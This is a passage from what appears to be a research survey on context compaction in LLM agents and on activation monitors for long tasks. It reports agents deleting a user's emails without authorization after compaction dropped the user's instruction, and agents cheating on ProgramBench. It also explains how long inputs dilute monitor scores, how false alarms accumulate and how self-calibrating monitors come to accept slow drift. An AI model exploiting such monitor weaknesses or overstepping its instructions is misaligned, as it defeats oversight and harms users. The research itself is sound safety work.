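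The second reduced version kept the guidance but blocked the lookup tool from returning earlier reasoning, so the agent couldn't recover the sentence in which it had made its decision. The agent still kept the decision in 40 of 70 runs (57%), compared with 25 of 70 (36%) for pi-vcc and Pi's default combined. The interval for the difference runs from 5 to 36 percentage points, so TC's advantage over the other methods doesn't depend entirely on access to the reasoning. The experiment wasn't designed to measure how much that access adds to TC.

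After compaction, an agent may not be able to see where it made a decision. Woolford and Suzuki propose that the decision can still survive through its explicit statement and through what they call its implicit consequences, meaning the words and actions that followed from it. In this session, the explicit statement appeared only in the agent's reasoning. At entry 64, for example, the agent reasoned that it could wrap the copy function if it could get hold of the TUI object. It then said in its visible text that it would check how an extension's interface was "wired to the TUI instance", and it searched Pi's code. TC keeps both that sentence and a short record of the searches, so a later reader, including the agent itself, can infer what the agent was planning.

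The runs without access to the reasoning fit this account. The agent quoted or paraphrased the "wired to the TUI instance" sentence in 28 of the 70 runs and kept its decision in 21 of these (75%). In the other 42 runs, it kept the decision 19 times (45%). In 34 of the 40 runs where it kept the decision, the agent mentioned the hook before looking anything up. The researchers didn't test the effect of deleting the sentence, so repeating it may partly be a marker of runs that were going well anyway. They describe the two carriers as an interpretation that they didn't test directly.

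The booking agent's decision to leave parser.py alone is recorded explicitly in the line about billing in its notes, and indirectly in the new file it created as a result to correct the times. If compaction dropped the line, the file would still suggest that the agent had meant to work around the parser, but the reason would be missing.

The same pattern appeared with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which continued the Qwen session from the same saved point. It kept the decision in 14 of 20 runs using TC without access to reasoning, and in 0 of 20 using Pi's default. Despite the small samples, the intervals (48–85% and 0–16%) don't overlap. All 20 default summaries described the session as a finished investigation that had found no hook. Terra therefore seems to have been affected more by its summaries than Qwen was, but its reasoning is hidden, so the researchers couldn't check how it used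 them. They left pi-vcc out of this comparison because it had cut off the user's request, and in five of ten trial runs Terra stopped to ask the user to finish the message.

An explicit statement can be short. Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, had a model rewrite agents' earlier reasoning as short notes, with instructions to keep conclusions, uncertainty and intended actions. The agents then solved 166 of 174 test runs, compared with 165 with the original reasoning. Hristov used only rewrites that had passed an accuracy check, so the result doesn't show how often models write notes this good. It does suggest that a compaction method could keep a decision like Qwen's without taking up much space.

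### Recognizing a plan or working it out again

Most agents that kept the decision had to rebuild the plan from Pi's code, because they never retrieved the original. Woolford and Suzuki went through the full record of every compacted Qwen run to see how this happened. They noted when the agent first mentioned the hook as workable and when it first re-read the file that contains Pi's copy code. The table combines the three main methods and the two reduced versions of TC. (The third row follows from their other totals.)

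| After compaction, the agent | Runs | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the hook, then re-read the code | 76 | 65 (86%) |
| Re-read the code without having mentioned the hook | 86 | 38 (44%) |
| Mentioned the hook but never re-read the code | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| Did neither | 34 | 0 |

Agents that already had the plan in mind when they re-read the code were about twice as likely to keep their decision as agents that had to work out the plan from the code alone. Of the agents that re-read the code, 70% had mentioned the hook beforehand with full TC, compared with 33% with pi-vcc and 23% with Pi's default. This explains much of the difference between the methods, since all the agents had access to the same code.

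These comparisons are exploratory because the researchers chose them after scoring the runs and did not randomly assign which agents had the plan in mind. The gap was also much smaller with full TC, where agents kept the decision in 17 of the 19 runs in which they had mentioned the hook before reading and in 6 of the 8 in which they hadn't. Perhaps TC's record helped agents interpret the code even if they hadn't yet put the plan into words, but eight runs are too few to tell.

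### What an observer could have predicted

A reader of the log at entry 333 would have found a clearly stated decision and could reasonably have predicted that the agent would hook the copy function. Without compaction, this prediction was right in all 15 runs, even though the agents made between 71 and 192 more model calls before finishing. With compaction, it was right in 109 of 210 runs across the five versions. The stated rationale was an accurate guide to the agent's behavior until compaction removed the support for it, and the number of steps since the decision made little difference.

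The log doesn't show this, because it still contains the decision after the agent's context has lost it. A better forecast would rely on what the agent said after compaction. When the agent mentioned the hook again before re-reading the code, it built the hook 86% of the time.

The agent's later explanation, that Pi's copy function had no hook, was false, but it probably does explain why the agent built a workaround. An observer who checked only whether the explanation was true might have discarded it, even though it was useful for predicting what the agent would do next.

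### How much one session can show

Woolford and Suzuki chose this session because it had gone wrong. They report finding only this one case and a handful of less clear ones, so their rates don't show how often compaction overturns decisions in general.

Broader evidence suggests that compaction often disrupts agents but seldom in exactly this way. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Partway through each task, a model cut the agent's history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent then continued. Across the 12 models tested in this role, the agent finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average. A model that compared the shortened histories of failed runs with the originals found that losing or reopening a settled question was rare, at 3.6% or less. Presenting an open guess as settled was far more common, at 46%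 of the runs that used up their allowed steps and 57% of the other failures. Similarly, Pi's default summaries presented an unfinished investigation as a negative finding.

The timing of the compaction probably also made this session unusually fragile. In the coding tasks that Chen and colleagues tested, the agent succeeded 86.9% of the time if it had already edited a file before compaction, and 53.0% of the time if it hadn't. Part of this gap may be because agents that have started editing are closer to finishing. But an edit also stays on disk, where the agent can find it again. Qwen had made its decision but hadn't yet written any of the extension, so it had no edit to find.

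A second concern is that Woolford was testing his own tool. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance and published the saved session and scoring materials, which limits how much their preferences could have influenced the results. To check whether the 90-minute limit had favored TC, they also scored the interrupted runs in other reasonable ways, and every conclusion stayed the same. But the original session had failed under pi-vcc, so it may have been a particularly hard case for that method. Pilot runs had also favored TC by a similar margin, so the researchers had a good idea of how the experiment would turn out.

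Independent researchers have found less evidence that the choice of method matters. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, compared five compaction methods on long research and programming tasks, and none beat an ordinary summary. They didn't test TC, and they scored the finished work, which an agent can often complete by re-reading its files even if it has forgotten its plan. In their tests, removing an agent's reasoning before summarizing lowered GPT-5.4's score on replicating research papers from 0.59 to 0.43, but didn't lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. How much the explicit carrier matters may therefore depend on the model. TC's benefits may also depend on the model, since Woolford found in an earlier study that its advantage in retaining facts and commitments shrank with the frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol.

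A run that abandoned the plan didn't necessarily produce bad work. A separate command for copying clean text is a reasonable design, and in 13 of the 56 runs that didn't keep the decision, the agent chose another approach because it seemed simpler or less likely to break. In one TC run, the agent found the hook again and called it "the real fix", but decided to deliver a smaller tool first and leave the hook for later. A developer might be happy with that, but anyone who had used the logged decision to predict what the agent would build would have been wrong.

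## An API agent's next actions after its history is summarized

Woolford and Suzuki followed a single decision through compaction. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's next actions with and without a summary at many points in many tasks, to find out how much compaction changes an agent's behavior in general.

The agent works in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday errands in simulated apps, such as those for payments, music and files. It acts by writing short pieces of code that call the apps' APIs, the commands an app accepts from other programs. The model MiniMax-M3 ran the agent and wrote the summaries, using the compaction method of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The apps keep their data, so the agent can look up a forgotten fact again. Permanent loss of facts is therefore unlikely to be the main reason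 for any change in its behavior after compaction.

### The same decision in four contexts

Each compaction merges the previous summary and the steps since then into an updated summary. For every decision between one compaction and the next, the researchers rebuilt the context in four versions:

- the full history
- the previous summary, followed by the recent steps word for word
- the updated summary, which covers the recent steps
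- the previous summary, with the recent steps left out

All four versions then continued with the same steps up to the decision. The researchers sampled 24 next actions from each version without carrying them out, and compared the main API call in each.

Their measure was the total variation distance. If P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of action a in two contexts, then

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|

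The distance is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if the two contexts never lead to the same action. In an invented example, the booking agent with its full history works around the parser with probability 0.7, reads the tests with probability 0.2 and edits the parser with probability 0.1. With a summary instead, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3.

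Small samples make this distance look larger than it is. If an agent is equally likely to choose any of five actions, two batches of 24 samples from the same context will be about 0.23 apart on average. Min and colleagues report noise-corrected distances without giving their formula. A common correction is to subtract the distance between two batches from the same context.

| Context | Distance from full history |
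|---|---|
| Previous summary and recent steps word for word | 0.149 |
| Updated summary | 0.233 |
| Previous summary, recent steps left out | 0.289 |

Leaving out the recent steps increases the distance by 0.140, and summarizing them in the updated summary reverses only 0.056 of that increase. By this rough measure, the summary preserves about 40% of the recent steps' effect on the next call. The 0.149 in the top row comes from earlier compactions of the older history.

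The total variation distance also limits how much less accurate an old explanation's predictions can become at the next step, because the probability of any action or group of actions can't change by more than that distance. Suppose an observer's forecasts of the next call are right 80% of the time when the agent has its full history. With an average distance of 0.233, the same forecasts would still be right at least about 57% of the time when the agent has the updated summary instead. Their accuracy could be higher, since many of the changed calls may have nothing to do with what the explanation predicts.

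### Errors, repeated calls and failures to stop

In a second experiment, the agent carried out its actions. At 590 compaction points, the researchers restored the apps' state and let the agent continue for up to five actions. The agent was given either the recent steps word for word or the updated summary plus the latest turn. The researchers ran each version three or five times, for 4,640 runs in total.

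The summary led to about 11 more blocked actions per 100 runs at the first action (a difference of 0.108). An action counts as blocked if AppWorld returns an error. The difference stayed positive for all five actions. Repeated calls rose by only 0.031 at the first action, but by more at the second. The agent seems to run into an error and then collect information it had already collected. An observer might mistake such a repeated call for a careful double check, when the agent no longer has the first result.

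The agent also had trouble recognizing that it had finished. The researchers sampled ten next actions at the last decision of each run that had included a compaction. At the tightest budget, about 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples with the summary and 66.6% with the full history. When they deleted the oldest turns until the history fit the same budget, it ended the task in 77.2%. Deleting old turns also removes most of the history, so a shortage of text can't explain why the agent carried on. Min and colleagues think that a summary turns an ordered series of actions and results into a description of progress, which makes it harder for the agent to tell where it is in the task. They acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate this effect from that of omitted or distorted information.

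Compaction also made the agent less consistent. On 168 test tasks, it solved 77.4% in both of two runs without compaction, and 59.5% in both runs with OpenClaw's summaries. The share of tasks it solved in only one of the two runs rose from 16.6% to 23.8%. Even a fresh explanation will predict a less consistent agent's behavior less well. In a separate set of 147 tasks, performance fell more as the budget shrank on tasks that had taken more steps with the full history, as one would expect if the damage builds up with each compaction.

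### Scoring a summary by what the agent does next

Whether an agent completes its task is a poor test of any one summary, since the agent may recover from a bad summary or fail for other reasons. Min and colleagues therefore built a verifier that scores each summary at the point where it replaces the history. It runs the agent from the same state with and without the summary, and counts the actions in each run that are blocked or repeat an earlier call. If G is that count and s the summary, the score is

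Q(s) = −(average G with s − average G with the history it replaces)

If the agent averages 1.1 such actions with the summary and 0.4 without it, the summary scores −0.7. The runs without it control for mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

The researchers used these scores to improve the instructions for writing summaries. They showed a model the best and worst of three summaries from each of 12 compaction points, without the scores or the agent's later actions, and asked it to revise the instructions. The agent's success rate on the test tasks rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% without compaction. With another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, the revised instructions raised the success rate from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% it achieved without compaction.

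The verifier detects only visible problems, such as errors and repeated calls. If a summary leaves out a ban on deleting emails, the agent can delete them without causing either, and the summary would still get a good score.

### Two histories with the same summary

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give a simple argument for why summaries can't preserve everything. Let C(H) be the summary of history H. Because a summary leaves things out, there can be two different histories with

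C(H₁) = C(H₂), H₁ ≠ H₂

Once the summary has replaced the history, the model receives the same text in both cases and can't recover the difference from it.

Suppose the booking agent's notes contain the billing warning in H₁ but not in H₂, and both histories have the same summary. The explanation "it leaves the parser alone because of the warning" implies that the agent would be more likely to edit the parser in H₂. But after compaction, its next action has the same probabilities in both cases, so the explanation no longer holds, even if the agent still leaves the parser alone. The same is true of any other explanation that depends on a difference between the two histories.

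Total variation distance shows how much must change. If P₁ and P₂ are the agent's action probabilities under the two full histories and Q its probabilities under the shared summary, then

TV(P₁, Q) + TV(P₂, Q) ≥ TV(P₁, P₂)

If the agent would leave the parser alone with probability 0.90 after seeing the warning and 0.20 without seeing it, the right-hand side is 0.70, so the summary must change that probability by at least 0.35 in one of the two cases. In a related result, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that if two histories clearly call for different choices, an agent whose memory merges them must do badly on at least one.

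More reasoning can't recover a distinction that the summary dropped. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that when a distinction is missing from agents' combined observations, they can't recover it through discussion, however many agents or rounds there are. They need a new observation that contains it. The booking agent may get one from the file it created to correct the times, or by reopening its notes. The argument therefore applies fully only to distinctions that exist nowhere outside the context, and it doesn't identify which ones a particular summary will lose.

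### What the formal results add

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a summary has to be. It treats compaction as a one-way message from a sender who knows the history but not the question to a receiver who has to answer the question from the message alone. Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades as one-way communication complexity. The paper proves that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a given level has exactly the length already known for the matching communication problem. No model can make up for the information missing from a shorter summary.

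The researchers tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8 on a list of 15,000 web addresses. They told it that the only later questions would be whether a given address was on the list. The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, a little under one bit per address. At that length, the lowest possible error rate is about 26%, and a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, would be wrong about a third of the time. Opus was wrong 50.5% to 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 2% when it had the full list. Its summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list.

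These limits matter for explanations that depend on many small details, such as which of several hundred files an agent has already checked. They can't explain why a summary would lose a one-line rule such as "do not edit parser.py". The theory also covers only a single compaction. How errors grow over repeated compactions is an open problem, although a summary written from an earlier one can't restore what the earlier one left out.

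Small differences at each step can add up. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, prove that if an agent's next-action probabilities with full and shortened histories never differ by more than εₜ at step t, the probabilities of whole runs differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_K)

With a difference of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, this limit is 0.63. An explanation can therefore predict each next step almost as well as before but describe the rest of the episode badly. (The averages from AppWorld don't fit into this formula, because it needs a limit that holds for every possible history.)

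They also prove that removing reasoning changes nothing if the agent's choices depend only on what remains. In their experiments, the agent later replanned or worked something out again in 67% of cases where a conclusion existed only in its reasoning, and in 36% of cases where it was also in code, files or tool results. Within the same tasks, the gap narrowed to about 20 percentage points (interval 1 to 37).

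Developers don't always need the agent's behavior to stay the same. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) judges a shortened history by whether the agent still performs its tasks, since many tasks have several good solutions. *FOCUS* (2026) sets the stricter goal of keeping the agent's likely future actions close to what they would have been with the full history. Only the stricter goal protects explanations, because an agent can perform equally well for different reasons, and developers can't detect that change from its success rate.

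### The rules that summaries drop

In their comparison of compaction methods, Salle and colleagues also checked whether summaries kept a task's rules. In ProgramBench, agents have to rebuild a program from scratch. Under three rules in the task prompt, they may not copy the original, use the internet or submit work that isn't original. The summarization prompt had an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist. A judging model counted how many of the three rules each summary kept.

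| Model | Rules missing, on average | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 of 3 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 of 3 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 of 3 | 0% |

These numbers may be slightly too low. A person checked 110 of the summaries and disagreed with the judging model 21 times. In 16 of those cases, the model had counted a rule as present when the person hadn't.

On average, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Part of this increase is probably because the GPT models, which lost more rules, also compacted more often and so produced a larger share of the later summaries. But losses should also build up because later summaries draw on earlier ones and nothing puts a missing rule back.

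Real users' instructions fared better overall. In 44 coding sessions between people and agents, Salle and colleagues found 269 constraints that still applied at compaction, and 81% of them survived. The summaries dropped only 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what to do or touch. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary mainly keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules. Specifications are also easier to recover because the agent's files often reflect them, whereas an untouched file doesn't show that the agent was told to leave it alone.

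Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much heavier losses in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They added instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" to histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of these instructions on average. The test was harder than Salle's real sessions because the compaction methods mostly relied on fairly small open models, the instruction usually appeared once at the very beginning, and many of the histories were separate conversations joined together. In one setting with histories of only 10,000 tokens, the summaries kept about 90% of the instructions. Both studies found that instructions on how to work are especially likely to disappear.

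### How "because it was told to" lapses unnoticed

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested what an agent does after such a loss. Their experiment is based on an incident from February 2026, in which Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. In the experiment, an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b was told "don't act until I tell you to" and suggested emails to delete. After compaction, it received a scripted request to continue that did not authorize any deletions.

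The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. Splitting the sessions by whether it survived gives this picture:

| Instruction in the summary | Sessions | Deleted emails |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| Present | 25 | 2 (8%) |

The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five ways of asking the agent to continue, so they aren't fully independent. The researchers also didn't choose which summaries lost the instruction, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

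In 47 sessions, the instruction not to delete emails was no longer in the agent's context, but the agent still deleted none. To an observer, the explanation "it isn't deleting them because it was told not to" would have seemed as good as before. But the agent may have held back out of general caution, or because it hadn't yet reached the point of deleting emails.

As with the coding agent's lost decision, the log still contains the instruction, so an observer wouldn't find the change by reading it. The summary can look complete, since it describes the goal, the progress and the next steps. Retained validity could stay close to 1 for a long time if an observer measured it on steps where the agent had no reason to break the rule. The difference appears only when the task gives the agent a reason to break it, and by then the emails may be gone. The trading agents, by contrast, drifted while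 their goal was still in the prompt, so an observer couldn't have found the cause by looking for missing text.

A rule's omission from the summary doesn't always explain why an agent breaks it. In the ProgramBench runs where agents cheated, the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues point out that the violation could even cause the omission, since an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to repeat it in a summary.

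Storing the rules separately from the summary seems to work well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any constraints into a separate list and attach the list after every compaction. The list retained over 90% of the constraints. When the researchers then gave a model two possible responses, it chose the one that obeyed the constraint 93% to 96% of the time with the list, compared with about 54% without it. But an agent can still break a rule that is in its context. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even when the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction.

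## Activation monitors on long inputs and whole tasks

Since a rule can drop out of an agent's context without anyone noticing, an operator may want an alarm that runs for the whole task. An activation monitor is a probe that scores the model's activations while the model works and raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. This takes little extra compute, because the model produces the activations anyway. But researchers usually validate such probes on short texts or single steps. In a long task, each score depends on far more text, and the monitor has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

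### A short request in a very long input

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long inputs made by surrounding short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

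A probe of this kind scores every token, so it needs a rule for combining the scores. The simplest rule is the mean:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation at token j, and w is the learned weights. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score +4 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token prompt, the mean is 1.5. In a 900,000-token input containing the same request, the mean is −0.9997, almost identical to the −1 of a harmless input.

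An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight:

score = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

where yⱼ is a processed version of the activation, q determines the token's weight and v determines its score. (The real probes add up several such scores, each with its own q and v.) Suppose each harmful token gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the short prompt, the harmful tokens then have nearly all the weight, and the score is close to 4. In the long input they have only 14% of it, because the ordinary tokens outweigh them by sheer number, and the score is about −0.3.

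In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of harmful long inputs and raised no false alarms on long inputs, which looks like dilution. Yet they write that attention weighting makes probes fire too often on long inputs. This could happen if a probe gives a lot of weight to harmless passages that look suspicious, since a long input contains more of them.

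Their alternative takes the highest token score, so harmless text can't dilute it, but adding text can only raise the maximum. If one ordinary token in a million exceeds the threshold by chance, and tokens are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has about a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm and a 900,000-token input about a 59% chance. The researchers therefore also tried a compromise that takes the highest weighted average across all ten-token windows. One odd token usually matters less this way, while a harmful request fills several windows.

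The table shows error rates in percent. The researchers set each probe's threshold on short prompts and used the same threshold for short and long inputs.

| How the probe combines scores | Short: false alarms | Short: missed | Long: false alarms | Long: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05 | 13.69 | 0.5 | 99.13 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 9.98 | 0.0 | 87.88 |
| Maximum | 0.3 | 15.31 | 7.76 | 0.4 |
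| Maximum, 20 sets of weights | 1.12 | 9.51 | 82.14 | 0.0 |
| Highest ten-token window | 0.7 | 8.58 | 1.23 | 3.03 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 0.6 | 9.40 | 1.17 | 1.34 |

The six probes perform similarly on short prompts, so those columns don't predict which ones will fail on long inputs. The last row shows that attention weighting can handle long inputs if the training data includes them, but including them made training 22 times as expensive. Many of the study's results have wide error bars, so the small differences between the better probes mean little.

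A harmful purpose that emerges over several messages is also hard to detect, and the windowed probe missed 26% of such conversations. Perhaps no ten-token window reveals such a purpose, though the training data also included only 41 of these conversations. An agent's task resembles them more than it resembles a single harmful request in a long piece of code. The study covers only inputs and doesn't test whether a probe could stop an agent partway through its work.

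### A good ranking can make a useless alarm

Researchers mostly report a probe's AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks examples and involves no threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) argues that a high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that an alarm will work.

Suppose a monitor scores 100 safe cases and some unsafe ones, and every unsafe case scores higher than 92 of the safe cases but lower than the other 8. The AUROC is 0.92. If the operator accepts false alarms on at most 5% of safe cases, only the five highest-scoring safe cases may exceed the threshold, so the threshold has to be above the score of every unsafe case, and the monitor detects none of the unsafe cases.

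Choosing probes by AUROC can favor one that performs worse at the threshold in use. In one of Gao's experiments, a monitor predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request. Training the monitor for low false-alarm rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at a 5% false-alarm rate made detection worse.

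### Many checks in one task

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If each check of a safe episode raises a false alarm with probability p, it stays silent with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, all n of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If false alarms are independent across checks, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check will interrupt about 40% of safe tasks that include ten checks (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

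| Independent checks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks with a false alarm | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.997% |

To keep the rate at 5% over 200 steps, each check could raise a false alarm only about once in 3,900 times.

Checks within one task are rarely independent, because the context at step 51 is mostly the same as at step 50. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks can be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do. Testing the monitor on more single steps doesn't narrow this range, so the operator has to measure how often false alarms occur over whole tasks.

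### How many safe tasks a threshold needs

The natural remedy is to take the highest score from each of a set of safe episodes and use these scores to set the threshold. How many episodes does this require?

Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score seen in m safe episodes. The threshold is too low if more than 5% of future safe episodes would exceed it. For that to happen, all m episodes must have missed the top-scoring 5%. Each one does so with probability 0.95, so the probability that all of them do is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident in the threshold, the operator needs

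0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

and therefore at least 59 independent safe episodes. A 10% threshold needs 29, and a 1% threshold needs 299. Fifty-nine checks within one episode don't count, because they aren't independent.

This requirement can be hard to meet. Gao tested a monitor on an agent that used customer-management software through a browser. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, and the test produced 2,237 readings, but only 23 independent safe cases were available for setting the threshold. That was too few even for the 10% level, so the monitor had to abstain. Gao therefore doesn't count its lack of false alarms as a success.

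Having 59 safe episodes doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches anything, and the calculation holds only if future episodes resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

### Thresholds that missed their target

Gao tested both points with a Qwen2.5-7B agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions. Right after the agent read a planted instruction, the monitors predicted whether the agent would carry it out. Gao ran each case ten times and treated the ten attempts as one unit, as if an operator kept retrying a task. The attempts are separate runs rather than steps of one episode, but false alarms can accumulate over them in the same way. Gao set the thresholds on 100 safe cases and kept them fixed afterward.

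| Monitor | Caught at 5% threshold | Caught at 10% threshold | False alarms at 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text only | 2 of 38 | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |
| Activations at last token | 2 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 18.7% |
| Text and last-token activations | 1 of 38 | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |
| Average activations | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 | 0% |

The monitor in the bottom row had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. At the 10% threshold, the last-token and combined monitors caught about half of these cases, but with nearly twice the intended rate of false alarms. The last-token monitor raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, it would raise that many or more only about 0.2% of the time, so the threshold probably failed to transfer to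 the new cases.

Gao labels the test insufficient because it had two fewer unsafe cases than the planned minimum of 40. Two more cases would hardly have changed the result for the monitor that caught none. But both of Gao's agent tests used one layer of one fairly small model, so they don't show that activation monitors fail in general.

Other evidence suggests that setting thresholds over whole runs works when conditions stay the same. *ConfGuard* (2026) monitors language-model agents that plan machine maintenance, and aims to flag no more than 5% of a healthy machine's readings. A threshold set on individual readings flagged 9.8% on average in one set of machines. Thresholds set on complete histories flagged averages of 2.1% to 3.4% when the calibration machines resembled those in use.

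A threshold that keeps false alarms low may miss most failures. *CURA* (2026), a monitor for agents that operate a computer, adds up suspicious signs across steps. At its 5% setting, it raised false alarms in 2.4% of successful runs and caught 28.2% of failures. The false-alarm rate comes from the same successful runs that set the threshold, so it doesn't show whether the threshold would work as well on other runs.

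An operator could instead let the threshold adjust itself as scores drift. However, *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that a monitor that keeps its alarm rate constant by adapting to harmless drift also adapts to a real fault that develops slowly, so its alarm rate stays on target throughout. Such a monitor could come to treat an agent's gradual departure from its instructions as normal.

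### Writing down what a reading is valid for

Gao proposes that developers attach an "Operational Validity Contract" to every monitor. The contract has eight fields, and changing any of them makes a new claim that needs its own evidence. The table shows the eight fields for a hypothetical monitor on the booking agent.

| Field | What it records | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The property or event to detect | The agent is about to edit a file it was told to leave alone |
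| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see at that moment | The agent's full context |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The same codebase |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the score | Just before each tool call |
| Unit | What the false-alarm limit applies to | One episode |
| Comparator | The simpler method to beat | A classifier that reads the same context |
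| Calibration | The cases and rule that set the threshold | Highest scores from 100 safe episodes |
| Cost | Computing, review time and losses from stopping the agent | Ten minutes of a developer's time per alarm |

The contract also distinguishes three levels of claim. "Representation accessibility" means that a probe fixed in advance ranks new cases well. "Restricted predictive value" means that the probe also improves on a capable monitor that sees the same text. "Alarm-policy validity" also requires that a threshold fixed in advance keep false alarms within the limit and catch enough unsafe cases.

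None of Gao's four tests reached alarm-policy validity. The AgentDojo and browser monitors reached only representation accessibility, because activations added no reliable information beyond the visible text. The monitors for refusals and high-stakes messages reached restricted predictive value. At the 5% threshold, adding activations raised the share of high-stakes messages caught from 38% to 64%, and the share of refusals from 61% to 72%. So activations can be well worth reading even when they don't yet support an automatic alarm.

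No field in the contract explicitly covers how far into a long task the reading applies, or whether compaction has happened. An operator could add this under timing, for example "steps 1 to 50, before any compaction", which would give the contract something close to a validity horizon.

### A frozen probe that kept its advantage

Some probes keep working when their inputs change. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models a list of eight pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The models often answered wrongly, but on those questions a probe could still identify the correct action word from the activations 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight.

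They then used the probe to detect wrong answers. They scored each answer by the probe's confidence, positive if the probe agreed with the model's answer and negative if it disagreed. Across 16 models, this score separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 AUROC. The probe's confidence alone gave no measurable improvement, so the gain came from accounting for disagreement between the probe and the model's answer.

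The researchers froze the probe and changed the test conditions for six models. The table shows the probe's average advantage over the model's confidence, calculated from their results for each model.

| Condition | Average advantage (AUROC) | Models with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.120 | 6 of 6 |
| New words in the pairs | 0.110 | 6 of 6 |
| New filler text | 0.104 | 6 of 6 |
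| New amount of filler | 0.086 | 6 of 6 |

This is evidence that some probes can keep working after some context changes without retraining. When the researchers combined two changes, five models kept the advantage. In the sixth, OLMoE-1B-7B, which had the smallest advantage to begin with, it fell clearly below zero.

The result is compatible with Gao's because it concerns ranking and involves no fixed threshold. It also only compares the probe with the model's confidence. If long filler makes both less accurate, the probe can keep its lead while detecting fewer errors.

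The task is also much tidier than an agent's work, where facts change. When a later instruction replaced one of the pairs, the probe did little better than guessing on the questions the model got wrong. A probe for remembered facts might therefore fail on facts that change during a task, as when the booking agent learns that billing has moved to another parser.

### What run length already predicts

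One should check how well much simpler rules perform before concluding that a monitor reads an agent's state. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service agents that fail without any error message, usually because they give up and hand the task to a person. In 660 runs with Llama 3.1 8B, the number of steps alone detected failure with an AUROC of 0.716.

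Their own monitor needs no examples of failure. It computes the average activation over steps from successful runs and measures how far each new step lies from it:

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d

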